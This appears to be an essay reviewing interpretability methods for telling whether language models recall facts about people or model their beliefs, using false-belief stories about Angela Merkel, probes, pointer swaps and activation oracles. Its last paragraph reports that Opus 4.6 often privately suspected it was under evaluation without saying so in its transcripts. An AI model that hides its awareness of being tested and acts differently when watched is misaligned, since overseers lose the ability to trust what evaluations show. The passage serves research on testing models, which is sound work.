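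In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has the belief. This standard is low enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, as Chalmers accepts in a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025). He ties each quasi-agent to the memory of a particular conversation, so the Darwin in one chat would be a different quasi-agent from the Darwin in another.

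According to Berger and Dung, Chalmers judges whether a model realises a character by how persistently it behaves like that character. If a model never stopped behaving like Darwin, calling its behaviour a performance wouldn't help predict it, so the model would have Darwin's quasi-beliefs. Nobody has settled how persistent the character must be. By this test, a prompted Darwin looks like a performance, because one more instruction can end it. A character-trained Darwin who defends most of his false beliefs when challenged is a better candidate for realisation.

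Congdon objects that if a single prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, those quasi-beliefs are better described as context-dependent predictions. This objection is strong against a character created by a prompt, but weaker against one that training has fixed in the weights. *Fictionalism about Personas* defends another view, that a persona is a fictional character the model writes. It argues that this view accounts for the same behaviour without having to explain how training could give a model the persona's mental states.

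This distinction bears on whether simulated people have moral standing. Berger and Dung doubt that a model gains such standing by playing a character or representing the character's mental states, since a book can describe rich experiences without deserving moral consideration. Even if a model realised a character in Chalmers's sense, that would not settle the question, because quasi-beliefs require no experience.

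### Representing a view without accepting it

A historian who knows that the aether does not exist can still explain what Darwin's contemporaries thought about it. A model could do the same if it represented truth and Darwin's agreement along different directions. Suppose $t$ and $e$ are perpendicular directions of length one, with $t$ standing for truth and $e$ for "Darwin would accept this". The relevant part of a statement's vector is then

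$$x = a\,t + b\,e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x\cdot t = a$$

The truth probe measures only $a$, however large $b$ is, so a model could represent Darwin's agreement very clearly without any change in its truth score. An accurate model of someone with false beliefs should represent that person's beliefs separately from what is true, as models that track beliefs in stories do for characters. The small shifts in the truth score under prompting are therefore compatible with either a shallow imitation of Darwin or a detailed model of his views.

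Sturgeon and colleagues found a candidate for the second direction by training another linear probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements. The probe was right 95.2 per cent of the time, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to that of the truth probe (cosine similarity −0.003). Llama therefore encodes a distinction between the errors people like Darwin would have accepted and those they would have rejected, and the truth probe hardly detects it.

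This second probe doesn't show that the model is simulating Darwin. The model's training text describes the history of science at length, so the direction could represent the stored fact that Victorians believed in the aether. The probe might also pick up differences in style, because the era-false statements included invented historical events, which may read differently from superseded theories. Berger and Dung also point out that researchers have no obvious way to tell whether a pattern of activity represents the model's own belief or a character's. The probe study doesn't report whether changing the vectors along this direction changes what the model says as Darwin.

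## Testing whether activity about a person goes beyond recall

Recall would be easier to distinguish from active modelling if recall and reasoning used separate parts of the network. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for such parts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

In one study, researchers used 30 recall questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and 30 reasoning questions. Some of the reasoning questions were puzzles in which the model had to infer the grammar of a language such as Chickasaw from a few translated sentences. The researchers found layers, attention heads and neurons that behaved differently on the two sets, then disabled them. Disabling the recall components lowered accuracy by 15 per cent on recall and 2 per cent on reasoning. Disabling the reasoning components lowered it by 14 per cent on reasoning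 and 3 per cent on recall. Disabling random components lowered accuracy by 2 per cent on each set.

This is weak evidence for separate circuits. A loss of 15 per cent is only four or five questions out of 30. The abstract reports the same pattern in three model families, but the experimental set-up describes only Qwen, and the conclusion leaves Llama and Mistral to future work. The text places reasoning in layers 17 to 27, but the list of layers that consistently specialise in reasoning contains only 1, 2 and 18. The components may also respond to the format of the questions, since a Chickasaw puzzle looks nothing like a question about a capital. Other reasoning questions were closer in form, but a model could answer some of them, such as which continent Paris is in, by recall.

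Even cleanly separating recall from reasoning would not show whether a model is modelling a person's mind, because a grammar puzzle also requires reasoning but involves nobody's mind. A better approach is to ask about one person and change one thing at a time, combining six tests from separate studies. No published work appears to have applied all six to the same model.

A model could be given two questions about Angela Merkel, the former German chancellor. The first is about her mother tongue, which is German. The second follows a story in which Merkel puts a folder in a cabinet and goes to lunch. Her colleague Thomas moves the folder to the desk and goes home, and a cleaner then puts it on the shelf. Merkel should think the folder is in the cabinet and Thomas should think it is on the desk, but it is actually on the shelf.

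### Changing the text and freezing the name

The simplest test is to keep Merkel's name and change the text before it. If the model recalls her mother tongue, it should answer "German" whether that text is a recipe, a weather report or the folder story, and the early-layer vectors at her name should hardly differ. If it tracks her belief, its answer about the folder should depend on the story.

This test can mislead in both directions. If a model simply outputs a location from the text, its answer will also depend on the story. A recalled answer can change too, because a false sentence about Merkel's language may cause the model to repeat it. A model might also output "cabinet" after any story because people often keep folders in cabinets, so each location should fill each role in the story equally often.

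The next test uses Hochman and colleagues' lock operation to freeze the vector at "Merkel" after the early layers. If the model is recalling a fact, it should still answer "German". The experimenter has to find the right layer to freeze for each fact, since a few facts needed processing up to layer 15 or 20. Replacing the frozen vector with one from a run about someone else should then remove the answer, as it did for more than 99 per cent of the main paths in both models that Hochman and colleagues studied.

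If the model is actively modelling Merkel's belief, freezing the name should often spoil the answer about the folder, because the labels that link characters to objects matter at the characters' names in the middle layers. This prediction is an extrapolation, since Hochman and colleagues tested only factual prompts. If the model still answers "cabinet", it may be tracking Merkel's belief at other words, such as "folder", which aren't frozen. If it no longer does, the later layers may simply have received a vector they couldn't use.

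Freezing the name doesn't fully isolate it either. In 50 per cent of LLaMA's main paths and 64 per cent of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass information from the name to later words. A recalled fact may therefore already be on its way to the answer when the freeze begins.

### Changing what the person knows

The most informative test varies whether Merkel receives new information. In one version, she is at lunch when someone moves a folder from a cabinet to a shelf. In the other, she watches the move. Only a record of her belief about the folder's location should differ between the two, from "cabinet" when she is at lunch to "shelf" when she watches.

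A model might pass the test by associating "watches" with the new location and "lunch" with the old one. Experimenters can guard against this by including stories in which Merkel watches through a camera during lunch, or stays in the room with her back turned. They should also vary the order in which the story mentions the locations.

Sahin and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a harder kind of story in which a character sees an object move and then hears, wrongly, that it is back in its old place. If Merkel sees the object move from the cabinet to the shelf and then gets such a message, a model that only checks whether she saw the move would answer "shelf". A model that tracks her belief should answer "cabinet" if she trusts the message.

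A probe used as evidence may read the wrong person's belief. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu et al., 2024) used probes and found that the models' internal representations favoured the beliefs of an all-knowing observer over those of the main character. A probe meant to read Merkel's belief about where the folder is could therefore be reading the folder's real location.

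### Swapping pointers between two people

If the model uses lookbacks, the question about Merkel should create a pointer to her place in the story. The experimenter runs the same story with a question about Thomas and copies only the pointer from that run into the run about Merkel. If the model is actively modelling her through lookbacks, it should now answer "desk", although the question still names Merkel. If the model is recalling her mother tongue, the same swap should not change its answer, because the pointer only identifies which character the question is about.

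Sahin and colleagues point out that with only two possible answers, a pointer is hard to distinguish from a general bias towards the old or new location. The desk is a third location, neither where the folder started nor where it is now, so "desk" is a much more specific result.

Prakash and colleagues used a simpler test that would make a good preliminary check. They asked about a character who wasn't in the story, so the model should answer "unknown". They then copied in vectors from a run whose story did include that character. If those vectors contain the relevant information, the model should name a drink instead.

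A swap may succeed partly because of how the researchers found the pointer. Prakash and colleagues trained a mask to pick out the part of the vector that produces the predicted answer, so the mask needs testing on stories that were not used to train it. Inserting a vector from another run can also cause errors by itself. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) compared ways of disabling an internal signal. On questions the study classed as local, setting the signal to zero or to its average changed the number of correct answers by between −14 and +17, while inserting the signal from an unrelated case reduced it by 8 to 76. The experimenter should therefore also copy a pointer from another run about Merkel, which ought to change nothing.

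### Replacing the mind, then the person

Even a successful swap might show only that the model can keep separate records for Merkel and Thomas. The next test replaces Merkel's belief with a photograph of the office or a copied list in a program. If the signal from out-of-date photographs also shifts the answer about Merkel, the model is using a general method for handling old information. If only signals from beliefs shift it, that would suggest something specific to minds, although differences in wording could also explain the result. Neither kind of signal should affect recall of her mother tongue.

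Sahin and colleagues also used a control story with no observer or photograph, in which the model only had to report the current state of the world. The pattern of heads that mattered for choosing the answer in this story correlated at 0.91 with the pattern for beliefs. Activity in these heads is therefore poor evidence that the model is modelling a mind.

Other research suggests that models do have some parts specialised for social reasoning. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, examined six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They scored each neuron $i$ by

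$$A_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on one of two versions of a question with different answers, and $L$ measures the model's preference between those answers. A neuron scores highly if it responds to the difference and the answer depends on its response. The top 0.1 per cent of neurons overlapped by 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. When the researchers replaced the activations of the top neurons for a social task, accuracy fell by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points on tasks in other domains.

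The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Han and colleagues examined MLP neurons, while Sahin and colleagues examined attention heads. Only two of Han and colleagues' nine social tasks concerned beliefs and goals, and their physical tasks covered properties such as buoyancy rather than old photographs. A model could use specialised neurons to understand a social situation and general attention heads to look up an out-of-date location. Han and colleagues also had no tasks on facts about people, so their results don't separate recall from social reasoning.

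The last test replaces Merkel with an invented person. The model should then be unable to recall the person's mother tongue, but its answer about the folder should stay the same. The model can still guess the language from the name, as it probably would from "Annelie Hofmann", so experimenters should use several names of different origins.

### A worked example with Angela Merkel

A third question shows what a mixed result might look like. A receptionist wrongly tells Merkel that a visitor comes from Moscow, while Thomas knows that the visitor comes from Madrid. Merkel leaves the visitor a note. In which language does she write it? The likely answer is Russian. The story never mentions that Merkel speaks Russian well, so the model has to combine this stored fact with her false belief about the visitor.

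These illustrative probabilities, which do not come from any experiment, show how the three questions might behave:

| Test | Mother tongue: "German" | Folder: "cabinet" | Note: "Russian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Unrelated text before the question | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Name frozen after the early layers | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Merkel learns the truth | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
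| Pointer swapped with Thomas's | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Out-of-date signal from photographs subtracted | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Invented person | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.21 |

The share of the original probability that a change removes gives a simple measure of how much the answer depends on what changed:

$$D = \frac{P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}}$$

For an invented person, $D$ is 0.89 for the mother tongue, 0.02 for the folder and 0.70 for the note. When Merkel learns the truth, $D$ is 0 for the mother tongue, 0.93 for the folder and 0.80 for the note. The model's answer about the mother tongue depends on who she is, its answer about the folder on what she knows, and its answer about the note on both. The note's two values add up to more than 1 because removing either piece of information spoils the answer.

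The experimenter could test what Merkel's name contributes to the answer about the note by adding to the prompt that the invented person speaks Russian. If the probability returned to about 0.70, the name had probably supplied only that fact. If it didn't, the model might also be using something else about Merkel, such as her dealings with Russia.

The tests can also give conflicting results. Suppose swapping the pointer left "cabinet" at 0.80, but the answer still changed when Merkel learned the truth. The model would still be responding to what she knows, but perhaps not through the lookback that the experimenter tried to change. I would give the most weight to the test that changes her information, because its prediction doesn't depend on a particular mechanism. No study has established how large $D$ must be to support any of these conclusions.

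### Opinions and inferences that are hard to classify

A model can seem to infer a famous person's opinion when it is recalling it. For example, Angela Merkel decided to speed up Germany's nuclear exit after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, and the training text discusses this at length. If a user asks what she would do about nuclear power after an accident abroad, the model could recall "close the plants" from that text, even though the answer sounds like a prediction from her character. To test this, experimenters could change details that would plausibly matter to her, such as the cause of the accident or the supply of other energy. An answer that never changes is more consistent with recall, although the model might also be reasoning badly.

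Inventing a new dilemma helps, but a model can still answer it by copying an opinion the person has already expressed. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) gave models a scholar's past work in one field and tested whether they could apply that scholar's way of thinking in another. The models often copied particular methods or experimental designs from the work, or ignored it. A model answering a new dilemma as Merkel could likewise be reusing a stored position of hers and changing only the nouns.

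A model can also reason from stored facts about a person without modelling anyone's current state of mind. For example, it might infer from Merkel's mother tongue which language she spoke with her parents. This answer requires an extra step and depends on her name, but it stays the same whatever she sees in the story. To judge whether she understood a joke that Thomas told in Finnish, the model has to combine facts about her languages with the situation, so this question belongs with the note example.

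### Probes that learn the label from the name

A probe can seem to detect a belief when it has only learned which name goes with which answer. Suppose Merkel is wrong about the folder in every training story and Thomas is always right. A probe could then score perfectly from the names alone, and it would keep doing so on new stories about the same two people.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave each word a random label and trained a second probe to predict those labels, which it can do only by memorising the words. The difference between the two probes' accuracies is the selectivity:

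$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random labels}}$$

If the belief probe scores 92 per cent and the random-label probe 88 per cent, the selectivity is 4 points, so the high score is weak evidence of what the model represents. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on grammar, the layer with the best accuracy was not the one with the best selectivity.

Another safeguard is to train and test the probe on different words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that memorising the training words then doesn't help the probe on the test. For beliefs, this means testing on people who don't appear in the training stories. It is also best to pair every name equally often with each location and each kind of belief, so that the name alone never predicts the answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*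 (2026) argues that random-label controls are unnecessary when the task leaves no such link to memorise.

A probe may also pick up wording that has nothing to do with names. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares its probes with classifiers given only the text of each scenario. A probe should beat the best such classifier, especially when the wording is misleading. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes that read which capabilities a request requires were right on 79 per cent of 220 deceptively worded requests, compared with about 62 per cent for three text-only methods. A probe's failure is harder to interpret because, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, it shows only that a linear probe could not read the property at that point in the network.

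### Tools that describe activity in words

Some newer tools describe internal vectors in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions about another model's vectors, as Choi and colleagues' decoder did for user profiles. An experimenter could ask such an oracle where Merkel thinks the folder is, but the oracle can also work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the vectors.

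An activation oracle can produce an answer itself instead of reading it from the vectors. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the original text from the vectors and answers from that. If it reconstructs the folder story, "cabinet" may be the oracle's own inference about Merkel. The oracle can also draw on its own stored facts, so it might answer "German" after recovering only her name.

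Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with Llama 3.1 and Ministral models, each with 8 billion weights. On a standard set of factual questions, a tool trained to answer in words using Llama's vectors was right 64 per cent of the time on average, and the same model given only the text also scored 64 per cent.

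The researchers then taught a model facts about invented people and used the tool to read these facts from the model's vectors. When the people's countries fitted their names, the tool named the right country 72 per cent of the time. This fell to 3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the attributes. When the names and attributes were both fictitious, the tool got nothing right, although the model had learned the facts. In the reverse experiment, the researchers taught the facts to the tool but not to the model. The tool still gave the attributes it had been taught 12 to 45 per cent of the time. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten options, but an accurate report of the model's knowledge would not have included them.

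A tool trained without questions gets no hint from them, but it can still make other errors. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a vector and another to rebuild the vector from the description. For Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions usually captured the theme but often invented details. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64 per cent of the claims about themes were plausible, but only 28 per cent of those about particular entities. A statement about Merkel and a cabinet is less reliable because it concerns particular entities.

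A natural language autoencoder describes a model's internal vectors in words, then rebuilds the vectors from that description, but accurate rebuilding doesn't guarantee that the description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by starting the training from deliberately false descriptions. The finished tool explained 68 per cent of the variation in the vectors, compared with 70 per cent for the normal version, even though 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible.

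Asking the same question repeatedly and keeping only consistent answers removes some invented ones. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and kept an answer only if it appeared at least eight times. Precision rose from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of cases remained. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that agreement across twenty answers was the best measure of confidence in free-text replies. When the possible answers are known, as with the cabinet, desk and shelf, they recommend having the oracle score each one directly.

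An oracle's consistent answers don't show where it got them, because an oracle that already knows Merkel's mother tongue may say "German" twenty times out of twenty. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Verbal tools are therefore more useful for suggesting what to test than for deciding whether the model is recalling facts about a person or modelling their mind.

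### From small open models to the strongest models of 2026

Most of the evidence for these tests comes from models whose weights anyone can download. The freezing and photograph experiments used models with no more than 27 billion weights. The research on lookbacks used models with up to 405 billion, but the largest dates from 2024. Findings about specific layers and neurons are unlikely to carry over to newer models, but the predictions about which changes should affect an answer don't depend on those details.

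When a model's weights are secret, outsiders can change the text, the information and the name, but they see only the answers and can't freeze vectors or swap pointers. Anthropic's work on Opus 4.6 shows that the companies that own the models can do more, though reading a vector in words is much easier than finding and swapping a pointer.

Many of the strongest models write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model might write "Merkel was at lunch, so she still thinks it is in the cabinet" and then copy "cabinet" as its answer. A test at the end of the prompt would miss this step, and freezing her name in the story would not directly affect the name when the model writes it again. The experimenter would have to repeat the tests at each relevant point in the written reasoning.

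Strong models may recognise the test as well. In 10 of 16 evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote down this suspicion. A model that recognises a false-belief puzzle could recall the standard solution, and the test would then measure recall instead of modelling. Unfamiliar stories reduce this risk, particularly those in which the standard solution is wrong, such as one where Merkel sees on a camera that the folder is being moved.
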